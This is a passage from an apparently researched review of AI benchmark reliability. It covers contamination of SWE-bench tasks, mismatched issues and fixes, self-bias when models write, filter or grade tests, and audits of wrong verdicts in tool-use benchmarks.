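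OpenAI first noticed that models were drawing on remembered project history when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI staff had considered almost impossible. In one Django task, the tests require a parameter named `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't specify. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the detail that Django had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1. That memory let it pass a test that would be unfair to an agent relying on the issue alone. A benchmark with many such tests can rank a model higher because it remembers the projects' history.

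In OpenAI's wider experiment, described earlier, GPT-5 questioned the other three models. It had the description, the fix and the tests, and could change its approach over 15 turns, so a model judge checked whether GPT-5 had given the answer away in the strongest cases. Given a short piece of one description, GPT-5.2 recalled the exact condition the developers had added. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced four lines of code from another fix, along with the comment above them.

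These results show that the models had seen some of the material, but they don't measure how many points it added to their scores. OpenAI found fewer and milder cases in SWE-Bench Pro, where no model could reproduce a complete fix word for word.

One defence is to keep collecting new issues. SWE-rebench compares the date of each issue with a model's release date and marks results that contamination could have affected. SWE-bench-Live started with issues from 2024 onwards and planned monthly updates. Models did much worse on both benchmarks than on SWE-bench Verified:

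| Model | SWE-bench Verified | Newer tasks |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | 35.2% | 21.9% (SWE-rebench, March–April 2025) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.1% | 11.2% (SWE-rebench, March–April 2025) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the OpenHands agent | 43.2% | 19.25% (SWE-bench-Live) |

Contamination may explain part of these drops, but the newer tasks could also be harder, or more of them could be broken. Engineers had removed many unfair tasks from SWE-bench Verified, while the other two benchmarks relied on automated checks. Badertdinov and colleagues acknowledge that unclear or unsolvable tasks may lower SWE-rebench scores.

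Comparisons within SWE-bench-Live avoid this difference in screening, and they show little sign of contamination. A model that had memorised older fixes should do better on older issues, but Zhang and colleagues found no clear relationship between an issue's age and Claude's success rate. Claude solved 23.0% of the 216 tasks from projects that SWE-bench also uses and 18.9% of the 1,103 from other projects. Zhang and colleagues interpret this four-point gap as a sign of overfitting to the familiar projects, but it could easily be chance with only 216 tasks in one group. These results don't rule out contamination in SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks had circulated for longer and were part of a well-known benchmark.

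A benchmark built from new issues that is free of contamination for today's models may be in the training data of the next ones, so builders have to keep replacing tasks and can't easily compare scores over time.

Another defence is to change the task so that no published fix exists. SWE-smith does this only partly by planting bugs, because the working code is still public and a model may remember it. *Tencent WorkBuddy Bench* (2026) avoids existing code in 46 of its 80 coding tasks, 24 of which reimplement software from scratch and 22 of which use entirely synthetic projects. This protects better against memorised fixes but loses the main attraction of repository history, which is that real developers needed the work done.

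### Finding mismatched issues and fixes

PAIChecker looks for tasks in which the issue and the pull request don't match. Wang and colleagues first examined all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified by hand and found mismatches in 68 (13.6%). The most common problem was a defective or incomplete fix that needed later work, found in 30 tasks. In 22, the pull request did more than the issue asked, and in 18, important details were added or changed in the discussion after the original post. Some tasks had more than one problem.

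This study avoids the selection problem in OpenAI's first audit, but its definition of a fault is narrower. Wang and colleagues counted a description as incomplete only if a maintainer had asked for more information or the participants had later changed the request. They found only one task whose tests required exact text that wasn't in the issue, while OpenAI found 49 with tests that were too strict about implementation. The 13.6% is therefore not an estimate of the share of all tasks that are faulty.

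In the same study, the mismatch rate was 24.3% in SWE-bench Multilingual and 44.3% in SWE-Gym, two datasets that people had filtered less carefully than SWE-bench Verified. Human review seems to have removed most of the vague descriptions and over-specific tests from SWE-bench Verified, but defective fixes were about equally common in all three datasets, at 6% to 8%. A reviewer who reads only the issue, the patch and the tests can't know that the maintainers later had to repair the patch.

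PAIChecker therefore also reads the discussions and searches GitHub for related pull requests. Three agents look for different kinds of mismatch, a coordinator checks their evidence, and a final agent compares their conclusions with the code. The final agent can remove a reported mismatch but can't add one, which limits false alarms.

With Gemini 3.1 Pro, PAIChecker classified 92.1% of SWE-Gym's 2,438 tasks correctly. Its precision and recall, both about 91%, imply that it would pass roughly 1,360 tasks, about 97 of them mismatched. Using it as a filter would cut the share of mismatched tasks from 44% to about 7%, but would also discard about 95 correctly matched ones. Tasks with other faults would remain.

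### Rebuilding and repairing tasks

*Change2Task* (Qi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses the difficulty of running old code by undoing an old pull request in a current version of the project, which already has a working environment. The pipeline first tries to reverse the patch directly. If the code has changed too much, it looks for the matching block in the current version, and if that fails, an agent rebuilds the old behaviour. The relevant tests must pass on the current code, fail once the change is undone, and pass again once it is restored. Other tests must pass throughout.

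Change2Task recovered tasks from 900 of 1,130 changes (79.6%). That yield isn't comparable with SWE-rebench's, because the changes came from existing benchmarks and already had usable tests. On the same 621 bug fixes, Change2Task recovered 500, compared with 387 for SWE-smith's method of undoing pull requests. The 900 tasks needed only 388 environments, which reduced setup time by 58%.

Four agents attempted each task in its original and rebuilt forms. They solved 41.1% of the tasks in each form, and the result was the same for both forms in 89.7% of the 3,600 pairs of attempts. Results sometimes differ even when an agent repeats an identical task, so the rebuilt tasks appear to be about as difficult as the originals.

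Matching the original results also means that rebuilding did little to remove the originals' faults. Vaughan argues that Change2Task avoids mismatches between issues and pull requests because it starts from real merged patches, but so does SWE-bench. Change2Task rejects ambiguous changes and those it can't separate from unrelated edits, but its pass-fail-pass check tries only one solution, so a test that required the name `get_annotation` would pass that check.

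Change2Task can also help with contamination if a company applies it to private code. Qi and colleagues made 1,000 tasks from 11 private repositories, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved only 14.6% of them in at least one of three attempts. The low score may reflect incomplete task descriptions as well as the absence of memorised answers. For 727 of the tasks, the description was just a tidied-up version of the pull request's title, which may leave out details that the tests require.

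In *Longtail-SWE*, Dobrovolskii, Badertdinov and Golubev (2026) try to repair flawed task descriptions and tests. They work with 13 less common programming languages, such as Haskell and Julia, where discarding every flawed task would leave too few. An agent attempts each task, and a model reads the attempt to judge whether the agent or the task was at fault. Another agent can then rewrite the tests or add missing requirements to the description. The process continues until three different models accept the task. The agents' attempts supply the alternative solutions that SWE-bench's original check lacks.

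Some tasks accepted by three judges still had faults. Dobrovolskii and colleagues selected 237 accepted tasks, mostly difficult ones, and collected 5,688 attempts from eight model setups. People and models used these attempts to find more faults in the tests, descriptions and grading software. They repaired what they could and removed 35 tasks (15%), including some whose tests didn't check part of the requested work or conflicted with the reference patch.

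## Does the model that writes or filters the tests distort the ranking?

Self-bias is the tendency of a benchmark to favour a model that helped make it. It can arise when a model that writes tests produces tasks it happens to be good at, or when a model that filters tests keeps the ones it can solve. Either effect could also help other models from the same developer.

Direct evidence of self-bias comes mainly from translation, chat and question answering. Researchers have checked for this bias far less often in tool-use benchmarks, where they mostly found no consistent advantage, with some large exceptions.

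### Translation tests that models wrote and graded

Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each build a translation benchmark by writing 200 texts in each of Bemba, Aymara, Luo and Kurdish. All three models translated every text into English, and the model that wrote each text graded its translations.

Xu and colleagues turned the grades for each text into ranks, with 1 as the best. They define a model's self-bias as

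bias(M) = r(M, M) − [1/(n − 1)] Σ r(M, O)

where r(M, O) is the average rank of model M on the benchmark made by model O, the sum covers every model except M, and n is the number of models. A negative value means that a model ranks itself better than the others rank it.

| Model ranked | On Gemini's benchmark | On GPT's benchmark | On Claude's benchmark | Self-bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.222 | 1.509 | 1.457 | −0.261 |
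| GPT-4.1 | 1.525 | 1.222 | 1.506 | −0.294 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.564 | 1.782 | 1.123 | −0.550 |

Gemini, for example, had an average rank of 1.222 on its own benchmark, 0.261 lower than the 1.483 it averaged on the other two (1.509 and 1.457). Each model came first on its own benchmark, so anyone who relied on only one of the three would have picked the model that built it.

Xu and colleagues also tested writing and grading separately. They isolated the effect of writing by keeping the model-written texts but scoring the translations with MetricX-QE, a specialised program unrelated to the three models. They then had the models grade translations of human-written texts to isolate the effect of grading.

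| Self-bias when the model | Gemini | GPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only writes the tests | −0.124 | −0.239 | −0.093 |
| Only grades the translations | −0.302 | −0.443 | −0.303 |
| Does both | −0.261 | −0.294 | −0.550 |

All three models were more biased when they both wrote and graded the tests than when they only wrote them, and Xu and colleagues conclude that the two biases compound. But Gemini and GPT were even more biased when they only graded. The texts were different, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that grading was the larger source of bias and that the two biases don't simply add up.

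The formula can also exaggerate an individual model's bias. When Claude ranks itself first, Gemini moves down, which makes Gemini's ranking of itself look more inflated. Xu and colleagues therefore describe their measure as relative. *Play Favorites* (2025), a study of model judges, similarly points out that a model may give its own work the highest score because it is biased or because the work is better. Telling these apart requires an outside measure of quality, such as human ratings.

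### Repetitive text and a partial remedy

Xu and colleagues trace much of the writing bias to a lack of variety. Each model's texts in Bemba and Aymara resembled one another more than they resembled the other models' texts, even when the topics differed. By the study's measure, 22.3% of Gemini's texts, 5.8% of GPT's and none of Claude's got stuck repeating the same words.

A model may handle its own repetitive text better than its rivals do, but the evidence is weak. The published percentages imply that, when translating the 89 repetitive texts Gemini wrote, Gemini removed the repetition from 12, GPT from 8 and Claude from 5. Repetition also can't explain why Claude had the largest bias when it did both jobs, though it is consistent with Claude having the smallest bias when it only wrote the tests.

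The models also seemed to avoid writing texts they couldn't translate. In the main experiment, they wrote a reference translation along with each text. When Gemini wrote the Bemba texts without translations, its error score for translating them rose from 2.7 to 8.5. Leaving out the translations didn't remove the self-bias, though. In a tool-use pipeline such as APIGen, where one model writes the request and its calls together, the model could similarly avoid requests it can't turn into correct calls.

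As a partial remedy, Xu and colleagues selected the 50 texts least like the rest from each set of 200. The table compares these with 50 random texts, with results averaged over Bemba and Aymara.

| Self-bias | Gemini | GPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing only, random texts | −0.207 | −0.240 | −0.053 |
| Writing only, most varied texts | −0.170 | −0.195 | 0.045 |
| Writing and grading, random texts | −0.342 | −0.256 | −0.616 |
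| Writing and grading, most varied texts | −0.250 | −0.265 | −0.600 |

More variety reduced the writing bias somewhat, but most of the bias remained for GPT and Claude when they also graded the translations.

The language of the tests mattered more. When the models wrote in English and translated into Bemba or Aymara, every self-bias stayed between −0.15 and 0.15. Xu and colleagues also had the models write and grade chat prompts. Gemini and Claude showed almost no self-bias in English, but in Bemba they showed −0.385 and −0.180 respectively. GPT's self-bias was about −0.2 in both languages. An English tool-use benchmark should therefore have less of this bias, although GPT's result shows that English doesn't always remove it.

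Bias was low when the three models ranked weaker open models. All three put Gemma 3 27B first, Mistral Large second and Qwen3-32B third, with similar average ranks. They differed mainly on Qwen3, to which GPT gave a somewhat worse average rank than the others did. Xu and colleagues conclude that leading models can reliably benchmark much weaker ones. One reason is that none of the models writing the tests was being ranked. Google develops both Gemini and Gemma, but Gemini gave Gemma an average rank between those from GPT and Claude.

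### Wrong answers as a source of self-bias

Tool-use tests usually have a definite outcome, so they resemble maths questions more than translations. In *SILENCER*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) studied self-bias in questions with definite answers. They divide a model's accuracy by the average accuracy of a group of reference models to adjust for differences in benchmark difficulty. Self-bias is this ratio on the model's own benchmark minus the ratio on a human-written one.

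Suppose a model scores 66% on its own benchmark, where the reference models average 60%, and 50% on a human-written one, where they also average 50%. The ratios of its score to their average are 1.10 and 1.00, so its self-bias is 0.10. The measure assumes the human-written benchmark is fair. If the model trained on leaked questions from that benchmark, the second ratio will be too high and the self-bias will look too small. Yuan and colleagues found signs of this in some models.

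Across the seven models tested, self-bias averaged 0.103 in maths and 0.058 in language understanding. The study then estimated how much of this bias came from each of three sources.

| Source of self-bias | How the researchers isolated it | Share in maths | Share in language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | The model answered human-written questions, and its answers became the key | 67% | 80% |
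| Choice of questions | The model wrote questions, and OpenAI's o3-mini reworded and answered them | 18% | 11% |
| Style | The model reworded human-written questions | 15% | 9% |

Errors in a test's answer key favor the model that wrote it, because models tend to repeat their mistakes. If a model records a wrong answer as correct and gives the same answer when tested, it passes, while another model that gives the right answer fails.

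Yuan and colleagues try to reduce each source of bias. The models pool their ideas for topics, reword one another's questions, and reconsider their answers after seeing the other models' answers. The method then mixes questions from several models, taking more from models whose benchmarks give results close to the combined results. Across three subjects and two ways of generating questions, average self-bias fell from 0.113 to 0.009. The average correlation with scores on human-written benchmarks rose from 0.655 to 0.833.

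Most of the reduction in self-bias came from mixing questions written by different models. For one generation method in maths, the first three steps reduced self-bias only from 0.121 to 0.100. An equal mix then cut it to 0.022, and the weighted mix to 0.014. Adding more models helped too, probably because each model's own questions then made up a smaller share of the test.

Mixing can make a ranking fairer even if some of the answers are still wrong. A model judge rated 87.7% of the maths answers correct before the models reconsidered them and 89.2% afterwards, so about one in nine was still wrong. If the models make the same mistake, it will stay in the mixed benchmark, and the weighting could even favour it because those models agree with one another.

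### Agreement with human-written questions

Another check on a generated benchmark is whether it scores models as a human-written one does. Majurski and Matuszek (2025), in *Grounding Generative Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora*, had 13 models write questions about passages from 12 existing datasets. They then compared models' accuracy on these questions and on the human-written questions about the same passages.

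| Multiple-choice questions written by | Correlation of accuracy | Correlation of ranking |
|---|---|---|
| A group of five models | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.58 | 0.80 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.28 | 0.75 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.54 | 0.25 |

GPT-4.1-mini did badly as a test writer because its questions were so easy that nearly every model scored close to 100%. Majurski and Matuszek suspect that its long, detailed questions made the answers easier to find. A strong model isn't necessarily a good test writer, since GPT-4.1 did worse than Llama 4 Maverick and several smaller models.

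Llama 4 Maverick had reworded most of the human-written questions to make sense without the passage, and it also produced the multiple-choice questions that agreed with them best. The rewording could have given it an advantage, although the results changed little when other models reworded the questions. On open-ended questions, the group's ranking correlation fell from 0.91 to 0.61.

The top of the ranking can be wrong even when the correlation is very high. Suppose five models score 30, 45, 60, 75 and 76 on human-written questions, and 32, 44, 61, 77 and 74 on generated ones. The correlation between the two sets of scores is 0.996, but the best model on the human-written questions comes second on the generated ones. The correlation is high mainly because of the large gaps between the weaker models. Majurski and Matuszek tested models ranging from a small 3-billion-parameter model to GPT-4.1,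 so their correlations provide little evidence about whether generated questions can separate two models with similar scores.

Self-bias can go unnoticed in the same way, because it may change only the rank of the model that wrote the test. *RankJudge* (2026) generated conversations to test 21 model judges, once with GPT-5.5 and once with Claude Opus 4.7. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.917, which rose to 0.979 when the two models that wrote the conversations were excluded. The bias therefore matters when comparing GPT-5.5 with Opus 4.7, but has little effect on comparisons among the other models.

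Some studies find no clear advantage for the test writer. In *From Static Benchmarks to Dynamic Protocol* (2026), four models wrote tests about spotting anomalies in text, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest on the tests GPT-4o wrote. GPT-4o could still have gained a few points on its own tests without overtaking Claude. *EpiQAL* (2026) had a second model rewrite a sample of its epidemiology questions, and the ranking stayed largely the same, but the sample used only 50 articles for each part of the benchmark.

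The model that writes the tests affects scores much more than rankings. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) tested seven model judges on flawed answers written by GPT-4o, then on replacements written by Claude Sonnet 4.5. The judges' scores on each type of flaw changed by an average of 17.8 points, but the ranking of the judges stayed similar. A model that checked how subtle the flaws were had rated both sets about the same, so it missed a large difference in difficulty.

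### How a checking model changes the ranking

A model can distort a ranking without writing any tests if it decides which ones to keep. Suppose two models each solve 60 of 100 tasks. They both solve 45, each solves 15 that the other doesn't, and neither solves the remaining 25.

| Tasks kept | Number | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 60% | 60% |
| Those the first model solves | 60 | 100% | 75% |
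| Those the first model fails | 40 | 0% | 37.5% |
| Those at least one of the two solves | 75 | 80% | 80% |

The two models are equally good on the full set, but filtering the tasks by the first model's results can put either one far ahead. Checking tasks individually wouldn't reveal the problem, because every task the filter keeps could be valid.

The filter also affects models that resemble the first one. A third model that solves 60 tasks, including 55 that the first model also solves, would score 92% on the tasks the first model solves and 12.5% on those it fails. Models from the same developer may well share strengths like this.

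These figures assume that each model gets the same result every time. An agent may fail a task it solved earlier, so the gaps would usually be smaller in practice. Hints also weaken the effect, because which tasks pass then depends less on what the checking model can do alone. Using several models to check the tasks, as in the last row of the table, treats those models more equally but still drops tasks that only a model outside that group could solve.

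Adversarial filtering keeps the test items that a model gets wrong. HellaSwag, a commonsense benchmark that Yuan and colleagues used for comparison, was made with a version of this method. Its builders used models to find machine-written wrong answers that were easy to detect, then replaced them with more convincing ones. *SearchArt* takes a milder approach and favours questions that its agent often gets wrong. Both methods make tests harder, but some of the added difficulty is specific to the model that did the filtering.

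*MM-ToolSandBox* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a tool-use benchmark built at Apple, used a solvability check that may have affected the top of its ranking. Agents in the benchmark use images and 511 tools to complete tasks for a simulated user. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the tasks, and Claude Opus 4.5 attempted each one after being given the expected result and a list of the right tools. Reviewers then examined 300 tasks, including those Opus had failed. They corrected about 50 and removed 42, which left 258.

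On the finished benchmark, Opus came first with 48.8% and Gemini 3.1 Pro came second with 48.1%, a difference of about two tasks. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the solvability check might have raised the scores of Claude models. The human review and the information given to Opus probably kept any effect small, but even a small effect could determine which model comes first.

### Self-bias in tool-use benchmarks

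Ma and colleagues also tested whether it mattered which model wrote the tasks. They had GPT-5.4 write tasks from the same outlines that Gemini had used, which produced 100 usable tasks. They then compared how four agents performed on these tasks and on 100 of Gemini's.

| Agent | Tasks by Gemini 3.1 Pro | Tasks by GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 52% | 43% |
| GPT-5.4 | 39% | 31% |
| Qwen 3.5-397B | 37% | 36% |
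| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 35% | 26% |

GPT-5.4 scored lower on the tasks it wrote, losing about as many points as the two Claude models. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.80 because GPT-5.4 and Qwen swapped places. These results are some evidence against self-bias, but with 100 tasks, differences of a few points could be chance. The new tasks also hadn't gone through the solvability check or human review, so some were probably faulty. No Gemini agent took part, so the experiment couldn't show whether Gemini benefited from writing the released benchmark.

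Kamiński and colleagues provide a larger test in DynamicMCPBench, whose tasks come from several model families. They had 17 agents from families that wrote some of the tasks, and compared each agent's success on its own family's tasks with its success on the rest. The average advantage was only 0.5 points, but individual results varied enormously:

| Agent | Own family's tasks | Other tasks | Difference |
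|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 52.2% | 24.0% | +28.2 |
| GLM-5.1 | 71.9% | 46.4% | +25.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 23.3% | 41.8% | −18.5 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 24.0% | 43.0% | −19.0 |

These differences cancel out in the average, which also gives extra weight to Qwen because it supplied six of the 17 agents. Weighting each family equally gives an advantage of about 2 points, which is still small.

Some families may have written easier tasks, so the large differences don't prove self-bias. GLM-5.1's result is unlikely to be due to chance, because the overall scores imply that GLM's family wrote about 115 of the 750 tasks. But if most agents did unusually well on those tasks, their being easier would explain the result. The drops for Claude Haiku and MiniMax are based on only about 25 to 30 tasks each.

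Kamiński and colleagues recalculated every agent's score without the tasks from its own model family. The new ranking correlated almost perfectly with the old one (0.997), but GLM-5.1 still fell from second place to third, as its score dropped from 50.3% to 46.4%.

*Toward Agentic Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Enterprise Retail Workflows over Heterogeneous Data Sources* (2026) separates self-bias from difficulty more carefully. Three models each wrote 560 questions about retail data, and the analysis adjusted for the difficulty of each question and the ability of each agent's model. It found no significant self-bias in any model family. The rankings barely changed from one question writer to another, though Google's Gemma 4 31B moved from third place to second on the questions written by Google's Gemini. These agents look up information, so the result may not apply to tasks that change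 records.

Keren and colleagues generated τᶜ-Bench with Gemini models, but Gemini-3-Flash's score fell more than Claude Sonnet 4.6's, so any self-bias didn't prevent a large drop. The new tasks differed in many ways, though, so this doesn't show how either model would have scored if another model had written them.

Wang and colleagues, who developed the SynAE framework, say that earlier assessments of synthetic tool-use benchmarks covered only single-turn tests. That leaves little evidence about self-bias in long conversations, where the same model may write the task, play the customer and check whether the task is solvable.

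### What remains when a program grades the final state

Grading by final state should remove the largest bias that Xu and colleagues found, because a program that compares databases is unaffected by a model's style. Model judges can show this kind of bias in tool use too. When Ma and colleagues replaced a Gemini judge with a Qwen judge, scores rose by an average of 6.8 points for Qwen agents and 1.3 for the others. The Claude judge used for the main results showed no clear bias toward Claude agents.

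Grading the final state also reduces the advantage of solving a task in the same way as the model that wrote it. *E-Bench* (2026) criticises an earlier benchmark for comparing agents' calls with those of a model that had verified the tasks, because this can favour one route to the result. *E-Bench* compares changes to a database instead. Grading the final state doesn't help if the environment itself rejects unfamiliar routes. DynamicMCPBench, for example, returns an error for calls its saved results don't cover.

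Wrong reference answers, the main source of bias in Yuan and colleagues' study, should bias tool-use tests in almost the same way. In a tool-use test, a wrong reference answer is a wrong target state. Suppose a model writes 100 tasks and records the wrong target state in 10. It and an equally capable rival each solve 63 of the 90 sound tasks. If the model repeats its mistake in 6 of the faulty tasks and the rival happens to make the same mistake in 1, the model scores 69% and the rival 64%. The ranking is unfair even though the program compared every database correctly.

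An execution check can miss such errors, but a model from another family might catch them if it works out the target state without seeing the recorded one. Final-state grading also doesn't affect which tasks are chosen, so a model can still write or select tasks that favor it. Nor does it reduce the biases from filtering.

A model often plays the simulated customer too. *Rufus-Air* (2026) tested four agents on τ²-Bench with three models as the customer, keeping the tasks, tools and grading the same. GLM-4.5-Air scored 57.0% on the retail tasks with Claude Sonnet 4 as the customer and 80.7% with Sonnet 5. Rankings were more stable than scores, but the top retail agent's lead shrank to 0.2 points with Sonnet 5. Scores from tests with different simulated customers therefore aren't comparable.

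A simulated customer could also favour agents from its own model family. In *EIBench* (2026), which tests how models handle people's emotions, the two models used as simulators each gave itself a higher score. Without those two models, the rankings had a correlation of 0.93. Under final-state grading the customer doesn't assign the score, but it could still give clearer information to an agent that phrases questions in a familiar way.

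*Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward* (2026) tested for self-bias in a system where models play the customer, track the state and judge the result. GPT-5 models stayed ahead of Gemini 2.5 models even when Gemini 2.5 Pro took over all three roles. Self-bias therefore can't fully explain GPT-5's lead, but it may still have a smaller effect that could reverse a close result.

To compare two closely ranked agents, a builder can have a model from a third family play the customer and drop every task that a model from either agent's family wrote or filtered. Both agents are then tested on the same tasks, which is fairer than the method Kamiński and colleagues used. They removed only the tasks from each agent's own family, which leaves the two agents with different tasks that may not be equally difficult.

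## How often do finished tool-use benchmarks give the wrong verdict?

The most direct way to find wrong verdicts is to have people read what an agent did and decide for themselves whether it succeeded. Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, did this for four widely used tool-use benchmarks. Three experts reviewed 496 runs, including the tool calls, their results and any changes to the environment, and disagreed with the official verdict on 92 (18.5%).

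### Where the experts disagreed with the graders

| Benchmark | Grader | Agent's model | Runs | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench retail | A program checks the final database and required statements | Kimi-K2.6 | 112 | 11 (9.8%) |
| MCP-Atlas | A model judge looks for expected claims in the answer | MiniMax-M2.7 | 89 | 12 (13.5%) |
| BFCL v4 | A program checks the calls and the final state | MiniMax-M2.7 | 200 | 40 (20.0%) |
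| LiveMCPBench | A model judge assesses the whole run | MiniMax-M2.7 | 95 | 29 (30.5%) |

LiveMCPBench, which tests agents on a large collection of MCP servers, had about three times τ²-Bench's error rate. Smaller differences in the table could be due to chance. For example, τ²-Bench had 11 errors in 112 runs, so its true rate could be from about 6% to 17%, a range that includes the rate for MCP-Atlas.

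Both grading programs and model judges made mistakes. BFCL's grader failed some good runs because of punctuation or parts of the environment unrelated to the request. It also stopped some conversations before the agent could correct an earlier mistake. In a sample of 50 longer conversations, it failed 25 runs, 20 of them because the final state didn't match the recorded one. Some of those 20 were real failures in which the agent left out a required action, but Vaghasiya and colleagues don't say how many.

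Of the 11 errors on τ²-Bench, 8 were good runs that the benchmark failed and 3 were bad runs that it passed. These partly cancelled out, leaving the agent's score about 4.5 points too low. The study gives no such breakdown for the other three benchmarks, so their scores could be too high or too low.

Because only one agent was tested on each benchmark, the study can't show whether wrong verdicts changed a ranking. The error rates might also differ for other agents. Vaghasiya and colleagues provide some evidence of this from Tool-Veritas, a rival benchmark they built. Programs check whether the required changes happened, and a model judges only matters such as how well the agent communicated. Across 70 tasks and six models, the benchmark's verdicts matched the experts' in 401 of 420 cases (95.5%). In the other 19, it failed a good run.

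That is a much better result than for the other four benchmarks, but the tasks also seem to be easier. The experts judged that GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, succeeded on 64 of the 70, two fewer than Claude Sonnet 4.6. Tool-Veritas's verdicts put it eight behind, because six of the 19 errors affected GPT-4o-mini and none affected Sonnet. A benchmark that is rarely wrong overall can still distort a comparison if most of its errors affect one agent.

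### Repeating the same evaluation 23 times

Vaghasiya and colleagues also ran LiveMCPBench's 95 tasks 23 times with the same setup. The scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, with an average of 69.4% and a standard deviation of 5.4 points.

This is a lot of variation for a 95-task benchmark. If an agent had an independent 69.4% chance of passing each task, the standard deviation of its score would be √(0.694 × 0.306 / 95), or about 4.7 points. Real scores should vary less, because an agent will reliably pass some tasks and fail others.

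The difference between two single runs of the same agent would have a standard deviation of 5.4 × √2, or about 7.6 points. If two models are run once each, a five-point lead is therefore very weak evidence that the higher-scoring model is better.

Some of the variation comes from the agent, which may make different calls each time. The rest comes from the grader. For every task in every run, a model writes a new list of things the agent should have done, and GPT-4.1-mini judges the run against that list. The benchmark includes steps written by people, but the grader uses them only if the model fails to produce a list. Vaghasiya and colleagues reran the agent and the grader together, so they can't say how much each contributed. Grading the same saved runs several times would isolate the grader's share.

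### Faults in the task and faults in the grader

A wrong verdict can come from the task or from the grader. If the task's request is unclear or its recorded outcome is wrong, even a grader that works as intended gives the wrong verdict. The grader is at fault when the recorded outcome is right but the program or judge checks the agent's work against it badly.

In Task 7 of τ²-Bench, which is faulty, a customer wants to cancel two reservations and asks what the other upcoming flights cost in total. The remaining two cost $402 and $306, so the agent answered $708. The test required the answer to contain "1628", a total that includes the reservations the customer was cancelling. The agent failed even though its calls and the final database matched the recorded ones.

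The task may have a second fault that the experts' review didn't address. Vaghasiya and colleagues list it under retail, but it appears to be Task 7 of the airline set. Cao (2026) reports in *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* that the recorded solution to Task 7 includes cancellations that the airline's policy doesn't allow. The experts judged whether the agent achieved what the user wanted, which is a poor criterion when the agent should refuse. Some of their other disagreements with τ²-Bench might have the same problem.

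*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) describes a faulty grader for one task in Toolathlon, a benchmark of long tasks across many applications. The agent must name three researchers who meet certain conditions. The grader looks for only two names, so an agent can write anything for the third and still pass. It also accepts anyone named Lei Zhang, a very common name, without checking where the person works.

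Some cases are harder to classify. In another τ²-Bench run, a customer asked to return two orders, and the agent transferred the customer to a person without processing either return. The grader passed the run because the recorded target state was an unchanged database and the test required nothing else. Vaghasiya and colleagues classify this as rewarding inaction. But if the store's policy allowed the returns, the target state was also wrong, and the grader would have failed an agent that processed them.

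The tools can also be faulty. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) compares tools' descriptions with what their code does in four benchmarks. In MedAgentBench, which simulates a hospital's electronic records, the tool for writing to the records doesn't change them. A grader that compared final states couldn't distinguish an agent that had submitted the right entry from one that had submitted none.

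### An automated audit of 168 benchmarks

The experts in the four-benchmark audit spent 89 hours reading 496 runs by hand, or about 11 minutes per run. Wang and colleagues instead built Auto Benchmark Audit, which uses Claude Opus 4.7 to look for faults. They applied it to 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks, at an average cost of about $0.60 per task.

One agent collects each task's instructions, files, tests and reference solution. A second agent reads them and reports any fault in the instructions, the environment or the grading. It must consider whether five experienced developers who saw only the request could reliably produce a solution that the tests accept. A fault is minor if expertise could make up for it, and major if important information is missing or the tests check the wrong thing.

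| Type of benchmark | Tasks audited | Tasks with a major flag |
|---|---|---|
| Maths | 3,060 | 13.2% |
| Coding | 5,041 | 14.1% |
| Agents and tool use | 3,337 | 20.6% |
| Professional work | 1,160 | 38.4% |
| Safety and alignment | 3,900 | 42.2% |
| All nine types | 34,285 | 25.7% |

These percentages count the faults a model reported, and people checked only a small sample of them. The next table shows how accurate the reports were. The figures in brackets also count partial matches. For BixBench and ScienceAgentBench, a partial match is a report that pointed to the right part of a task but didn't identify the fault.

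| What Wang and colleagues compared the reports with | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 21 faults that Terminal-Bench 2's maintainers fixed | 67% (81%) | 58% (71%) |
| 24 faults that experts corrected in BixBench, a set of biology tasks | 63% (79%) | 50% (71%) |
| 12 confirmed faults in ScienceAgentBench, a set of data-analysis tasks | 83% (92%) | 41% (52%) |
| Human review of 56 major flags from 12 well-known benchmarks | Not measured | 73% (91%) |
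| Human review of 25 major flags from SWE-bench Verified | Not measured | 92% (96%) |

The first three precision figures are probably too low, because the lists may leave out real faults. On seven Terminal-Bench 2 tasks that the maintainers hadn't changed, people reviewed 11 more reports and fully agreed with eight.

Some false alarms are persuasive. In one Toolathlon task, the agent has to fill in a spreadsheet with official sources for various AI models. The auditing model reported that, for one of them, the grader accepted only a personal copy of the code. The human reviewer did not consider this a fault.

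False alarms raise the estimated fault rate, and missed faults lower it. A rough correction is to multiply the share of flagged tasks by the precision and divide by the recall. For agent benchmarks, 73% precision and 67% recall give 20.6% × 0.73 / 0.67, or about 22%, so the two kinds of error nearly cancel out. This is only an illustration, because the precision and recall come from different benchmarks, and the Terminal-Bench 2 audit also used records of agents' runs, which the main audit didn't.

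OpenAI's audits suggest that the main audit missed many faults in coding tasks. The main audit gave major flags to 21 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, while OpenAI's engineers found serious faults in 82. In SWE-Bench Pro, it gave major flags to 85 tasks, while OpenAI found serious faults in at least 200. OpenAI used different criteria, but if its findings are right, the main audit found at most about a quarter of the faulty tasks in SWE-bench Verified and two fifths in SWE-Bench Pro.

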